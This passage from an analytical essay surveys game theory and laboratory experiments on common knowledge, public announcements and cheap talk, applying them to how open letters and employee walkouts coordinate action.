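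When people need less than 50 percent confidence, they may hardly need a public event at all. According to Morris and Shin, if a fact has probability 1 − d at the outset and everyone starts from the same beliefs, the probability that it is common p-belief is at least

1 − d(1 − p)/(1 − 2p)

for any p below one half, whatever the communication system. If the fact is 95 percent likely and p is one third, this is 90 percent. Chwe's argument is therefore strongest where a failed attempt costs more than a successful one is worth, as it may for an employee who could lose her job.

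Common p-belief is never enough when people choose from a continuous range and each wants to match the others as closely as possible. In another of Morris and Shin's examples, two retired generals want to meet on a long street with an open-air bar at one end and a restaurant at the other. They prefer the bar in dry weather and the restaurant in wet weather. One can see the weather, while the other has a forecast that is nearly always right. In dry weather, the first moves slightly towards the restaurant in case his friend has the wrong forecast. His friend adjusts in response, and the adjustments build up until both choose the same spot whatever the weather. *How Much Common Belief Is Necessary for a Convention?* (Shin and Williamson, 1996) shows that, in general, conventions of this kind can depend only on events that are common knowledge whenever they occur. A public call to stop work on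 Monday therefore requires less common knowledge than a call to slow down in proportion to the danger.

### Global games

Ordinary differences of opinion can cause the same trouble as the generals' strange system of messages. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed this in 1993 with what they called global games, in which each player has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of the payoffs. In 1998 Morris and Shin extended the approach to large groups, using speculators who attack a currency as their example.

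Suppose the employees of a large industry are deciding whether to join a walkout, which succeeds if the share who join exceeds some figure s. If everyone knew s, and it lay between 0 and 1, everyone joining and everyone staying out would both be equilibria. But suppose nobody knows s exactly, and each person has only a private estimate with a small error. Those whose estimates are very high stay out, because they think the walkout would fail even if everyone joined. People with slightly lower estimates expect many others to be in that group, so they stay out too. A similar chain starts from people with very low estimates, who join whatever the others do. The two chains meet at a single cut-off, and people join if their estimates are below it and stay out if they are above it.

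Someone exactly at the cut-off has no idea how her estimate ranks among everyone's. She thinks that the share of people with more encouraging estimates is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent, so the chance that more than s will join is 1 − s. She needs this chance to be L/(1 + L). The walkout therefore succeeds only if

s < 1/(1 + L).

With L = 1, the walkout succeeds if it needs fewer than half of the employees, but with L = 4, it succeeds only if it needs fewer than a fifth. Even tiny private errors prevent many walkouts that everyone would have liked to join.

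Public information can change this. Let a be the precision of what everyone knows in common, such as a published report on how large the walkout has to be, and let b be the precision of each person's private estimate. Precision is 1 divided by the variance of the error. Kuhle (2013), in *A Global Game with Heterogenous Priors*, gives the condition from Morris and Shin's later work. There is a single outcome for every cost of joining and every content of the report if and only if

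√b / a ≥ 1/√(2π), or about 0.4.

If private estimates have a standard error of 10 percentage points, several outcomes become possible once the report's standard error falls below about 20 points. Even a report about half as accurate as each person's private estimate can have this effect, because everyone knows the others have read it.

The outcome depends on the report's content. If L = 1 and a report with a standard error of 14 points estimates that the walkout needs half of the employees, Kuhle's equations have two stable solutions. In one, the walkout succeeds if it needs fewer than about 99 percent of the employees, and in the other only if it needs fewer than about 1 percent. The report allows a much larger movement than private information would, but people could also use it to coordinate on staying out.

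Suppose that the true figure is 45 percent and the report mistakenly gives it as 70 percent. The only solution is then one in which nearly everyone stays out of the walkout. Without the report, the walkout would have succeeded, since 45 percent is less than half. Chwe is right that publicity has an effect of its own, but that effect can be to stop a movement that would otherwise have succeeded.

Open disagreement reduces this power. In Kuhle's version, people start with different opinions about s, and everyone knows how those opinions differ. If their standard deviation exceeds about 40 percentage points, only one outcome remains, however precise the other information is. This happens because a divided group has few moderates whose choices depend on what they expect others to do. Kuhle also finds versions of the game in which a very precise public signal leaves a single outcome instead of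 several.

People can sometimes coordinate without a public signal if they can see each other. In Grafenhofer and Kuhle's *Observing Actions in Bayesian Games* (2019), each person privately observes roughly what share of the others are taking part. If nobody's estimate is off by as much as 50 percentage points, everyone can tell full participation from none, and many outcomes are possible again. Grafenhofer and Kuhle mention that banks traditionally have large lobbies so that queues do not reach the street, where they might start a run. Their earlier paper, *Observing Each Other's Observations in the Electronic Mail Game* (2018), changes Rubinstein's game in a similar way. Each player can see fairly reliably what the other has received, much as a general might watch his messenger cross the first valley safely. The players can then coordinate without common knowledge. These results suggest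 that Chwe's ceremonies are one of several ways to learn what others will do.

### Too much weight on public information

If people respond to a statement partly because others have read it, they may give it more weight than its evidence deserves. Morris and Shin worked this out in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002). Each person in their model chooses a number and wants it to be close both to the truth and to other people's choices. Let r be the importance of matching others, between 0 and 1. Someone who cared only about the truth would give the public signal a weight of a/(a + b). In equilibrium people give it

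a/(a + b(1 − r)),

which is larger whenever r is above zero.

Suppose private information is 16 times as precise as the public signal and r = 3/4. The best estimate of the truth would give the public signal a weight of about 6 percent, but people give it 20 percent. Their average squared error is 28 percent larger than if there had been no public signal. Private errors tend to cancel out across a large group, while an error in the public signal pushes everyone the same way. Morris and Shin concluded that more precise public information can make society worse off, which many readers took as an argument against openness by central banks.

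The economist Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that the model mostly supports openness. A slightly more precise public signal does harm only if

a < b(1 − r)(2r − 1).

The right-hand side is never more than b/8, so private information must be more than eight times as precise as public information. Svensson thought this unlikely for a central bank, which has a large research staff. He also showed that if the two are equally precise, people do better with the public signal than without it.

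The model may also exaggerate the harm for a campaign. Morris and Shin assume that one person's gain from matching others is another's loss, so society gains nothing from coordination. The employees planning a walkout do gain from acting together. Svensson's condition is easier to doubt in their case, though, because a short public statement may contain much less information than thousands of employees have privately. If so, their wish to act together could lead them all to make the same mistake.

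### Whether conventions need common knowledge

In *Do Conventions Need to Be Common Knowledge?*, Binmore (2008) argues that Lewis was wrong to make common knowledge part of the definition of a convention. Something can hardly ever become common knowledge in a large society, so on Lewis's definition new conventions could hardly ever get started, yet they do. Hume's two rowers, for example, adjust their strokes until the boat moves smoothly, without thinking about what each knows about the other. Binmore contrasts this kind of trial and error, which even fish and insects can manage, with a tradition in game theory that deduces behaviour from what ideally rational players know.

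He also thinks that the electronic mail game depends on an unnecessary simplifying assumption. In Rubinstein's version, the computers send the confirmations automatically. Binmore and Larry Samuelson found in 2001 that coordination becomes possible again if messages are costly and players can choose whether to send them.

The argument works well for habits that people can practise, and it helps explain how the Monday prayers in Leipzig became a meeting point for protesters. It helps less with a walkout or an open letter, where people may get only one attempt and the first few to act may lose their jobs. Binmore's own example of Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right one morning in September 1967, shows the limits of trial and error, because drivers could not safely have changed sides a few at a time. They needed a public date, but they did not need to be certain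 that every other driver had heard it.

### Lederman's sailboat

In *Uncommon Knowledge*, Lederman (2017) argues that people may never have common knowledge, even of something in plain view. In his example, two ideal reasoners, Roman and Columba, are on a game show. The hosts show them a toy sailboat with a 100 cm mast, then replace it with one that has a 300 cm mast. If the new mast is taller and both press a button, each wins $1,000. Anyone who presses alone, or presses when the new mast is not taller, pays $100.

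Roman and Columba can both see that the mast is far taller than 100 cm. But things look slightly different to different people. If the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman, then for all he knows it looks 299 cm tall to Columba. He also knows that if it looks 299 cm tall to her, then for all she knows it looks 298 cm tall to him. After about two hundred such steps, the chain reaches a possibility in which the mast does not look taller than 100 cm. Their knowledge of what each other knows fails at that level, so it is not common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm.

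Defenders of common knowledge can reject the step about perception, or they can change what they mean by the term. Bozdag and Roy (2025) do the second, returning to Lewis's account of public events, in which a fact can be public even if the endless levels of knowledge do not follow. *Who's afraid of common knowledge?* (2024) accepts that arguments of this kind are sound for ordinary people. It keeps the theories, but holds that they are about ideally rational people, who differ from us in kind, and that they do not predict our behaviour. This defence is of little use to Chwe, who wants to explain what real crowds do.

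The payoffs in the game show suggest a better defence. Losing $100 is only a tenth as bad as winning $1,000 is good, so L = 0.1 and each player needs only a one-in-eleven chance that the other will press. They can both press without anything close to common knowledge. If the fine were $2,000 instead, L would be 2 and the logic of global games would apply. If all nearby heights were also about equally likely, ideal reasoners would never press, however tall the mast was, because doubt would spread upwards from masts close to 100 cm. Real people looking at a 300 cm mast would surely press. Lederman's argument therefore counts against the claim that coordination requires unlimited levels of knowledge, but not against the more modest claim that people find it easier to coordinate on something they can all see the others seeing.

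### People who stop after a few steps

Real people probably press because they do not carry out two hundred steps of reasoning. In models with limited depth of reasoning, each person works through only a few steps and assumes that others stop even sooner. For the generals with L = 4, such a model starts with generals who attack as soon as they know that the enemy is unprepared. A first general who expects this of the second wants one confirmation before attacking, since without it he thinks it more likely than not that his message got lost. A second general who expects the first to wait for a confirmation wants to hear that it arrived. Each further step of reasoning adds one message to the number they need, so generals who reason three steps ahead need only a few messages rather than an endless chain of confirmations.

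The result depends heavily on what the simplest generals are assumed to do. If they stay in camp whatever they hear, the more thoughtful ones will stay there too. A public proposal to act on a certain day may help because it gives people a natural first guess about what others will do, and they then reason only a few steps, which may not be enough to make them abandon it.

Most of Chwe's examples still hold when people's reasoning is limited, because coordination in them fails at a low level of reasoning about what others know. On the bus, Maya has to think only one step further than Tom, so eye contact helps both people who think two steps ahead and those who could continue indefinitely.

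## Laboratory experiments on public and private information

### The butcher and the baker

If eye contact helps Maya and Tom because neither has to guess what the other knows, people should also take more risks together after a public announcement than after private messages with the same content. Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker tested this in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*. The study included four experiments with 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*.

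In an experiment described in *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, the Association for Psychological Science's report on a 2016 talk by Pinker, participants imagined that they were bakers. A baker could make dinner rolls for a small, certain profit or hot dog buns for a larger one. The buns would pay off only if the butcher made hot dogs that day, which he would do only if their price was high enough. In the private version, a messenger told the baker the price, and the baker had no reason to think that the butcher had heard it. About 10 percent of participants made buns. In one version with shared knowledge, the messenger also told the butcher, but the butcher did not know that the baker knew. In another, the butcher knew that the baker knew the price, but did not know that the baker knew he knew it. Just under half of the participants made buns in these two versions. When a loudspeaker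 announced the price to everyone, about 90 percent did.

Thomas gave similar figures in the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015). Across different payoffs and group sizes, about 15 percent of participants tried to coordinate when they had private knowledge, 50 percent when they had shared knowledge and 85 percent when they had common knowledge.

These are individual choices, but coordination requires both partners to take the risk. If each did so independently at the rates Pinker gave, they would succeed about 1 percent of the time with private knowledge, a little under a quarter of the time with shared knowledge and 81 percent of the time with common knowledge. One partner would take the risk alone about half of the time with shared knowledge, compared with 18 percent of the time with either private or common knowledge.

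The extra level of shared knowledge made little difference, and the large jumps came when the butcher learned the price at all and when the announcement became public. Bolander and colleagues point out that participants found it hard to tell different levels of shared knowledge apart, and that their attempts to coordinate did not follow the payoffs. By the rule for Ana, people should become more cautious when they stand to lose more from failure. Participants may instead have treated the loudspeaker as a sign that it was safe to go ahead, without working out how safe. Some may also have guessed that the researchers had included the loudspeaker for a reason.

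### When people avoid common knowledge

People sometimes prefer to keep a fact from becoming common knowledge. *Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing in human social life* (De Freitas, Thomas, DeScioli and Pinker, 2019) covers experiments on innuendo, embarrassment, charity, bystanders and markets.

In a study of innuendo by James Lee and Pinker, participants read about Michael, who drives his colleague Lisa home after dinner. As they pass his apartment, he says something that ranges from a remark that it is still early to an explicit invitation to have sex. Participants then judged what Lisa was thinking, what Michael thought she was thinking, and so on. When he was explicit, they remained certain at every level. When he only hinted, they became less certain with each level, so Lisa could understand the hint and refuse it while both of them carried on as colleagues. An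 employee who hints to a manager that a product is unsafe can likewise carry on as before if the manager ignores the hint, but loses that option by signing an open letter.

In another experiment, Thomas, DeScioli and Pinker had people sing Adele's "Rolling in the Deep" to a recording of judges, which the singers took for a live video feed. All the singers thought the judges were watching them. Some believed the judges did not know that the singers could see them too, while others believed the judges knew. The second group was much more embarrassed. Publicity can also change how a good deed looks. *Maimonides' Ladder* (2019) takes its title from a twelfth-century ranking of charitable gifts by the philosopher Maimonides. He ranked gifts high if the giver and recipient did not know each other's identity, and near the bottom if the gift was common knowledge between them.

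The experiments on bystanders are the most awkward for anyone who hopes that publicity will lead to action. Suppose that several people see someone who needs help, and one helper is enough. Each would help if nobody else did but would rather leave it to the others. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. As Pinker explains in Behavioral Scientist, each person's best strategy is to help with a probability that depends on the costs and on how many others could step in. If c is the cost of helping, v is what each person loses if nobody helps, and there are n people, that probability is

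1 − (c/v)^(1/(n − 1)).

When helping costs a bystander a quarter of what each would lose if nobody helped, each bystander helps 75 percent of the time in a group of two but only 29 percent of the time in a group of five. The chance that nobody helps rises from 6 percent to 18 percent.

This reasoning assumes common knowledge of the emergency. Someone who thinks she alone has noticed it has to act, but if everybody knows that everybody has noticed, each person can hope that someone else will act. *Recursive mentalizing and common knowledge in the bystander effect* (2016) found that people with common knowledge became less likely to help as the group grew, as in the classic bystander effect. A public warning could therefore be less effective than a private one when only one person needs to act, such as an official with the power to open an inquiry.

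### How many levels people follow

The loudspeaker experiment does not show that people think about what others know. De Freitas and colleagues note that a public event might make people want to coordinate without reasoning about beliefs. Corals, for example, release their eggs and sperm together at the full moon without thinking about other corals. In two studies from August 2026, De Freitas and colleagues asked participants about these beliefs directly.

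In the first study, 60 people recruited online read stories about two neighbours, Edward and Sally. In one, a car crashes in front of them while they are talking in their garden. In a second, Sally hears about the crash from her roommate, who also tells her that Edward saw it, but Edward does not know that she has heard. In a third, each privately learns that the other knows. Participants rated how sure they were that Edward was having each of a series of increasingly nested thoughts, from "a car crash just happened" up to a thought with six layers of one neighbour knowing what the other knows.

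When the crash was public, average confidence was 88 out of 100 for the crash itself, 76 for two levels, 74 for four and 73 for six. Someone who could follow only a few levels and knew nothing else should have lost confidence much faster. Participants seem to have inferred the deeper levels from the fact that the neighbours saw the crash together, much as Lewis's account of public events suggests.

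De Freitas and colleagues also showed participants a sentence with 18 levels, which nobody could be expected to follow, and asked whether it was justified. When the crash was public, 63 percent said it was, and 23 percent wrongly said so when only Sally knew that the other knew. The second study used animations of two security guards who see a student spill coffee in a library. Of its 57 participants, 90 percent accepted the 18-level sentence when the guards could see each other watching. When bookshelves hid the guards from each other, 18 percent still accepted it, and average confidence in the deeper thoughts was between 30 and 36 out of 100. That confidence should have been close to zero, because neither guard could know that the other had seen anything.

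An event can be conspicuous without being public. De Freitas and colleagues give the example of residents who each look through a gap in their curtains and see an obvious act of vandalism in the courtyard, but don't see the others watching. The results suggest that a sizeable minority of people would overlook this difference. However, both studies were small, and participants only judged what fictional characters knew, with nothing to lose if they were wrong.

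### When shared knowledge feels like common knowledge

Participants in the Canteen Dilemma, an experiment by Bolander and colleagues, could lose a lot. In this game, two coworkers arrive at work ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10, and each knows only her own arrival time. They want to have coffee together in the canteen, but if either arrives at 9:00 or later, both should go straight to their offices. The worst outcome is for one to go to the canteen and the other to her office.

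A player who arrives at 8:40 knows that she and her colleague both have time, because he must arrive at 8:30 or 8:50. But if he arrives at 8:50, he knows she might arrive at 9:00, so he may go to his office. She should then avoid the canteen at 8:40, and the same argument applies at 8:30 and every earlier time. Arriving earlier adds levels of shared knowledge, but it never becomes common knowledge that both have time. The two players can be sure of making the same choice only if they always go to the office.

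The 680 online players played in pairs for up to ten rounds. Each started with a $10 bonus and lost part of it in every round. They also stated how certain they were that their partner had made the same choice, and this affected how much they lost. A player who claimed the highest certainty lost 1 cent if both went to the canteen, 2 cents if both went to the office, and $9.21, nearly the whole bonus, if they went to different places.

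Most players took the risk of choosing the canteen. About half chose it at 8:50, when their partner was equally likely to have arrived at 8:40 or 9:00. Those who arrived at 8:30 or earlier were very confident that the canteen was safe. Two players who always chose the office would have kept $9.80 each, but the average player kept $2.36, and 53 percent lost everything. Another 122 students at the Technical University of Denmark, who played up to 30 rounds without real money, also switched from canteen to office at around 8:50, although fewer of them lost everything.

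Bolander and colleagues call this "the curse of shared knowledge". Each player may still have reasoned well. Someone who arrives at 8:20 and understands the whole argument should still go to the canteen if she expects nearly everyone who arrives at 8:10 or 8:30 to go there. The losses occur around the time when most people switch. Two players who always switch at the same time will still go to different places in one round out of six on average, so they have only a 16 percent chance of completing ten rounds without a mismatch.

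The experiment cannot fully distinguish players who mistook shared knowledge for common knowledge from players who expected their partners to make that mistake. Answering follow-up questions, players said they had common knowledge, which suggests they made the mistake themselves, but some may have been using the phrase in its everyday sense.

Participants in the baker story seem to have been much more careful than the canteen players, since only about half of them made buns when they had shared knowledge. Bolander and colleagues attribute the difference to how much participants had to work out for themselves. The baker story spelled out who knew what, including what the butcher did not know, while the canteen players had to discover the gap in their knowledge, and few did. Employees in a busy chat group are more like the canteen players. Nobody tells them which colleagues missed a message,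 so they may feel surer of each other than they should.

### Advice on a screen and advice read aloud

A third group of experiments varies how publicly advice is given. Devetag, Hosni and Sillari (2012), in *You Better Play 7*, had 90 students in Rome play 13 rounds of a game in which two people each choose a number from 1 to 7. Both players earn more points when the lower of the two numbers is higher, and anyone who chose a higher number than their partner loses points for the difference. Each player gets 13 points if both choose 7 and 7 points if both choose 1, but a player who chooses 7 while her partner chooses 1 gets only 1 point. The computer matched each student with a random partner in every round.

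After three rounds, all the students except a control group received a suggestion to choose 7. In one treatment, it appeared on each student's screen, with no indication that anyone else had seen it. In the message treatment, each student also had to send the suggestion to her partner and received confirmation that the partner had read it. In the common knowledge treatment, the experimenter read the suggestion aloud once.

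| Treatment | Students | Average forecast of others' choices in round 4 | Both partners chose 7, rounds 4 to 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 16 | 4.6 | 14% |
| On each screen | 30 | 5.5 | 27% |
| Exchanged as a message | 26 | 6.2 | 52% |
| Read aloud | 18 | 5.9 | 29% |

Reading the suggestion aloud did no better than showing it on private screens, and the exchange of messages beat both, although Devetag and colleagues had expected reading aloud to work best. Students in both screen treatments saw the suggestion again in every round, while the read-aloud group heard it only once. This difference does not explain the whole result, because in round 4, just after the experimenter had read the suggestion aloud, 60 percent of that group chose 7, compared with 80 percent in the message treatment.

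One reason may be that the private treatment was not very private. Students who saw the suggestion only on their own screens forecast that others would choose higher numbers, so they probably assumed that everyone had received the same advice. A student who had just clicked to send "pick 7" to her partner may also have felt that she was signaling her own intention at no cost, as well as learning what her partner knew. The result rests on few independent observations, because the suggestion was read aloud in only two sessions and students in a session played each other repeatedly.

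Students also did not need to be very confident in their partners for 7 to be the best choice. A student who thinks her partner will choose either 7 or 1 does best with 7 as long as she thinks 7 is at least 50 percent likely, which corresponds to L = 1 in the example of the ten colleagues. In larger groups, the lowest number anyone chooses counts for everyone, so with the same payoffs she would need to be much more confident in each of the others. In a group of 14, she would need to think each of them about 95 percent likely to choose 7, if their choices were independent.

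Chaudhuri, Schotter and Sopher studied such groups in an experiment published in 2009, which Devetag and colleagues summarise. Earlier players left advice for later ones. When every new player could read all the advice, and this was common knowledge, groups still ended up with the worst outcome. They reached the best one only when someone also read the advice aloud. Strictly speaking, advice is common knowledge when it is common knowledge that everyone has received it. But a player who gets it on paper may wonder whether the others have read theirs, and one careless person is enough to spoil the result.

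The content of the advice also mattered, since many of the earlier players had recommended the safe choice. Later experiments gave mixed results. Bangun and colleagues found in 2006 that a recommendation was enough for two players to coordinate, even when nobody read it aloud. In 2010, Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit gave every player in groups of five the same recommendation to aim for the best outcome. When the groups changed in every round, the recommendation failed whether or not the experimenter read it aloud, and only a publicly announced increase in the bonus worked. Groups that stayed together generally coordinated without any help.

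### Speculators with public and private estimates

Economists have also tested the theory of global games, which predicts that small private errors can remove the multiple outcomes that public information allows. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels did this with 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona, and first reported the results in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001). Students sat in groups of 15 and could not talk to each other. Option A paid a fixed sum, either 20 or 50 points. Option B paid Y points, but only if enough of the group chose it, and otherwise nothing. In most sessions the number required was

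(80 − Y)/4,

so a higher Y meant both a larger reward and an easier target. When Y was 60, B needed five people, and when Y was 40, it needed ten.

The computer drew Y at random between 10 and 90. In 13 sessions everyone saw the exact figure. In the other 12, each student saw a private estimate that could be up to 10 points too high or too low. Each student made 160 such decisions and learned after every ten how many people had chosen B and whether B had succeeded.

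When A paid 20 and everyone could see Y, any cut-off between 20 and 76 would have been an equilibrium, as long as everyone used the same one. If group members trusted one another completely, they would choose B whenever Y was above 20. The theory of global games predicts a cut-off of 44 for people with almost exact private estimates. Groups with public information quickly settled on cut-offs between 20 and 44. They chose B more often, succeeded more often and earned more than groups with private estimates. Their cut-offs varied no more between sessions than those of groups with private information, so Heinemann and colleagues found no sign that public information had made behaviour less predictable.

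However, the published version, *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004), reports only small differences between the two conditions. An experiment by Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter found no significant difference, and *Sunspots in Global Games* describes behaviour in both experiments as close to the theory's predictions. Unlike the bakers, students in the 2001 report responded to the payoffs. When A paid more, they required a higher Y before choosing B, as the theory predicts, although their exact cut-offs differed from the predicted ones.

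Morris and Shin predicted from their model that people would give public signals more weight than the signals' accuracy justifies. In *Measuring agents' reaction to private and public information in games*, Cornand and Heinemann (2013) recreated the model's incentives in a laboratory. Participants gave the public signal more weight than an equally precise private one, and they gave it even more when matching others became more important, but still less than they would in equilibrium.

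In Morris and Shin's formula, if the two signals are equally precise and r, the importance of matching others, is 3/4, the equilibrium weight on the public signal is 80 percent. Someone who assumes that the others simply report their best guess of the truth, and adjusts only to that, gives it 69 percent. In a working-paper version, Cornand and Heinemann conclude that among people who reason only this far, a more precise public signal always makes the group better off. Participants still used their private signals even when matching was all that counted and everyone could have matched perfectly by ignoring them. So the danger that a public statement will drown out what people know privately is probably real but smaller than the theory suggests.

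### Why the results differ

The gap between 10 percent and 90 percent in the baker experiment is much larger than the differences that Heinemann and colleagues found. This is mostly because "private" meant different things in the two experiments. The baker who hears from the messenger has no reason to think that the butcher knows about the opportunity, and learns this only when the information is public. The students with private estimates already knew that all 15 of them had estimates, how accurate these were and what everyone would earn, so public information only added the exact value of Y.

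After a few rounds, the students had also seen what their group did at different values of Y, so they no longer needed a public figure to form an expectation. This fits Binmore's view that people can establish a convention by trial and error. Practice helped less in the Canteen Dilemma because no common cut-off could remove the risk.

The two kinds of experiment also measure different things. Psychologists report how many people take a risk in a situation designed to make publicity matter. Heinemann and colleagues varied Y over a wide range, so the choice was often obvious. When A pays 20, nobody should choose B if Y is 15, and everybody should if Y is 85, whatever they know about each other. An effect confined to middle values of Y can be small on average but large for a group facing those values.

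The baker experiment is therefore the better guide when people do not know whether others are aware of an opportunity, while the economists' experiments are better when people know that everyone is interested but not how many participants are needed. An experiment that paid bakers and butchers over many rounds, and let them see each other's choices, would show how much of the gap remains after practice. Devetag and colleagues came closest to this design, and in their experiment the advantage of a public announcement over a private one disappeared.

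### From the laboratory to an open letter

In some ways an open letter works less well than an announcement read aloud in a laboratory. Participants in an experiment cannot miss the announcement and can see that nobody else has missed it. A letter on a website is more like the advice that Chaudhuri, Schotter and Sopher made available to everyone but did not read aloud. People can find the letter and know that others can too, but they cannot tell who has read it.

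Group size also matters. The groups in these experiments had between two and fifteen members. In the earlier experiments that Heinemann and colleagues review, pairs reached the best outcome even in unfavourable conditions, while groups of 14 to 16 did so only after succeeding in an easier version. A letter may have thousands of readers, but a group that size does not always need everyone to take part. Coordination may be easier to start in a campaign that can succeed with a tenth of its supporters than in a game where one person can ruin the result.

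The experimenters also told participants what they and their partners stood to gain. The baker knew that the butcher would profit from selling hot dogs, and was unsure only whether he had heard the price. Someone who reads a letter about a dangerous technology may not know whether the danger is real, whether her colleagues care about it, or how many of them it would take to change a company's plans. She can learn something about all three from the signers' names. Experiments that fix everyone's payoffs in advance cannot show how much of a letter's effect comes from this information and how much from its publicity.

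Anonymous strangers have no shared history or reputation to protect, whereas colleagues can ask each other's views in private first and remember who kept quiet. The groups that stayed together in the 2010 experiment needed no announcement, so a team that has worked together for years may not need one either. Signatories at rival companies are more like strangers, so they probably depend more on a public signal.

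In laboratory experiments, an announcement reaches only the people who have to coordinate. Employers also read open letters, and a company that learns the names of its critics can respond before they agree on what to do next.

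## Whether a signature predicts action

When an open letter appears with 500 names on it, everyone can soon know who signed, but it is much less clear what the signers will do next. Many letters ask only for a name, and signers can go back to work the next day without changing anything they do. Such a signature is close to what economists call cheap talk, a message that requires no sacrifice to send and doesn't bind the sender.

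### Aumann's argument

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin 1996) uses two tests to judge whether a listener should believe a costless message about someone's plans. A message is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry out the plan once she expected the listener to believe her. It is self-signaling if she wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. A message telling a friend which restaurant she is going to, sent in the hope that he will join her, passes both tests, while a promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma fails both.

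Aumann's *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) deals with a harder case, in which a message passes only the first test. Farrell and Rabin retell it as a stag hunt between Artemis and Calliope. The first number in each cell is Artemis's payoff.

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

If Artemis thinks that Calliope will hunt stag with probability p, hunting stag is worth 9p to her and hunting rabbits is worth 8p + 7(1 − p), so she does at least as well hunting stag only if p is at least 7/8. Even if she has decided to play safe and hunt rabbits, she gains by promising to hunt stag, because she gets 8 if Calliope goes after the stag and leaves her all the rabbits, but only 7 if Calliope hunts rabbits too. She would make the same promise if she meant it, so Aumann concluded that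 Calliope learns nothing from it about what Artemis will do.

The argument depends on the hunter who plays it safe getting an extra point when the other takes the risk. In the example with ten colleagues, Ana got 0 for staying silent whatever the others did, so she had no reason to mislead them. If she used the unsafe product herself, she would benefit from others speaking out against it even if she stayed silent, so she might promise to join them just to get them to start.

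Farrell and Rabin acknowledge the force of Aumann's argument but suspect that talk will still do "a good deal" to get the hunters to hunt the stag. If Artemis expects Calliope to believe her, she gets 9 by keeping her promise and only 8 by breaking it. She has a reason to break it only if she doubts that Calliope will believe it. Farrell had suggested in 1988 that the order of events might matter. Aumann's argument is compelling if Artemis decides before she speaks, but less so if she speaks first.

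Farrell and Rabin apply the same reasoning to two rival firms, one of which proposes that both cut output. The proposal is not self-signaling, because a firm profits from its rival's restraint whatever it plans to do itself. Antitrust law nonetheless discourages such conversations between competitors, and Farrell and Rabin think experiments and common sense generally support this policy.

### Experiments with promises

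Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, had pairs play a game without the extra point. The safe option earned a player 800 whatever the partner did. The risky option earned 1,000 if both players chose it and nothing if only one did. In the last 11 of 22 rounds, both players took the risk 0 percent of the time when neither could communicate, 53 percent when one could announce a choice beforehand, and 90 percent when both could. These results do not test Aumann's argument, because a player who planned to choose the safe option gained nothing by misleading her partner.

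Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested whether stating an intention helps pairs coordinate, using students in Barcelona. In each of ten rounds, one member of every pair indicated which option she intended to choose, and then both chose. With Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten, both chose the risky option 86 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent among pairs who could not send messages. Two versions with smaller losses from failure gave similar results.

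When Charness had participants play a prisoner's dilemma, 79 percent of the messages promised cooperation, but only about 10 percent of the people who promised it cooperated. Honesty alone therefore does not explain why participants kept their word when they did.

The detailed results also give Aumann some support. Across the three versions of the stag hunt, senders chose the safe option 30 times, and in 19 of those cases they had promised to take the risk. People who planned to stay safe did tend to make the same promise as everyone else. But the other 300 senders took the risk, whereas only about a third of players did so without messages. The promises seem to have worked mainly by changing people's decisions, and much less by revealing decisions they had already made.

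The experiment also supported Farrell's point about timing. When senders had to choose before writing their messages, and receivers knew this, both took the risk only 38 percent of the time. Two of the six groups almost always took the risk, two soon stopped almost entirely, and two were still divided after ten rounds. A signature may therefore predict action better if people sign while they are still deciding what to do than if they have already decided to do nothing more.

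In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001) got results closer to Aumann's prediction. Both players sent messages, and 81 percent of the messages promised the risky option. Players chose it only 42 percent of the time, up from 19 percent without messages. Even when both had promised to take the risk, only half of the choices were risky. When they repeated the game used by Cooper and colleagues, the figure was 96 percent. Charness later tried their payoffs with messages from only one player, and both took the risk 84 percent of the time. The difference could be due to the number of senders, the handwritten slips or the participants. Messages helped in all of these experiments, but by very different amounts.

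Larger groups are more like the readers of an open letter. In *The effects of costless pre-play communication* (Blume and Ortmann, 2007), groups of nine played eight rounds of games like Devetag and colleagues' game, in which everyone does best if all choose 7, the highest number. In the sessions with messages, each player first announced a number, and a screen showed how many had announced each one, much like a tally of anonymous signatures.

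In one version, earnings depended on the lowest number anyone chose. By the end, most players chose 7 in six of the eight groups with messages and in none of the four without. In the other version, earnings depended on the median choice, so one cautious player did little harm. By the end, most players chose 7 in seven of the eight groups with messages and in two of the eight without.

A majority is not enough when the lowest choice counts. Players in that version earned an average of $7.60 with messages and $4.44 without, out of a possible $10.40. Players in one group with messages earned only $3.90, less than in any group without them. In the two groups where most players did not end up choosing 7, many had announced 7 and then chosen a lower number. People who have seen a few such promises broken have less reason to believe later ones.

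### What makes a signature informative

The experiments gave everyone the same payoffs. In a real workplace, some people are ready to act and others are not, and an observer wants to know which of them signed. That depends on how many people would sign without being ready to act:

odds after seeing a signature = odds before × (share of the ready who sign) / (share of the others who sign).

Suppose that 20 percent of a company's engineers would join a walkout over safety, so the odds that a given engineer would join are 1 to 4. A general letter about the importance of safety attracts signatures from 90 percent of those who would join and 60 percent of those who would not. A signature multiplies the odds by 1.5, which raises the probability from 20 to 27 percent. A second letter gives the date on which the signers will stop work and lists their names and job titles. Only half of those who would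 join sign it, along with 5 percent of the others. A signature on this letter multiplies the odds by 10, which raises the probability from 20 to 71 percent. In Aumann's argument, those who would act and those who would not are equally likely to sign, so a signature does not change the odds.

| | General letter | Specific letter |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 660 | 140 |
| Signers who would join the walkout | 180 (27%) | 100 (71%) |
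| Non-signers who would join | 20 (6%) | 100 (12%) |

Nearly everyone who would join the walkout signs the general letter, so an engineer who refuses to sign it probably would not join. Refusing to sign the specific letter is weaker evidence, because half of the people who would join are too cautious to sign it.

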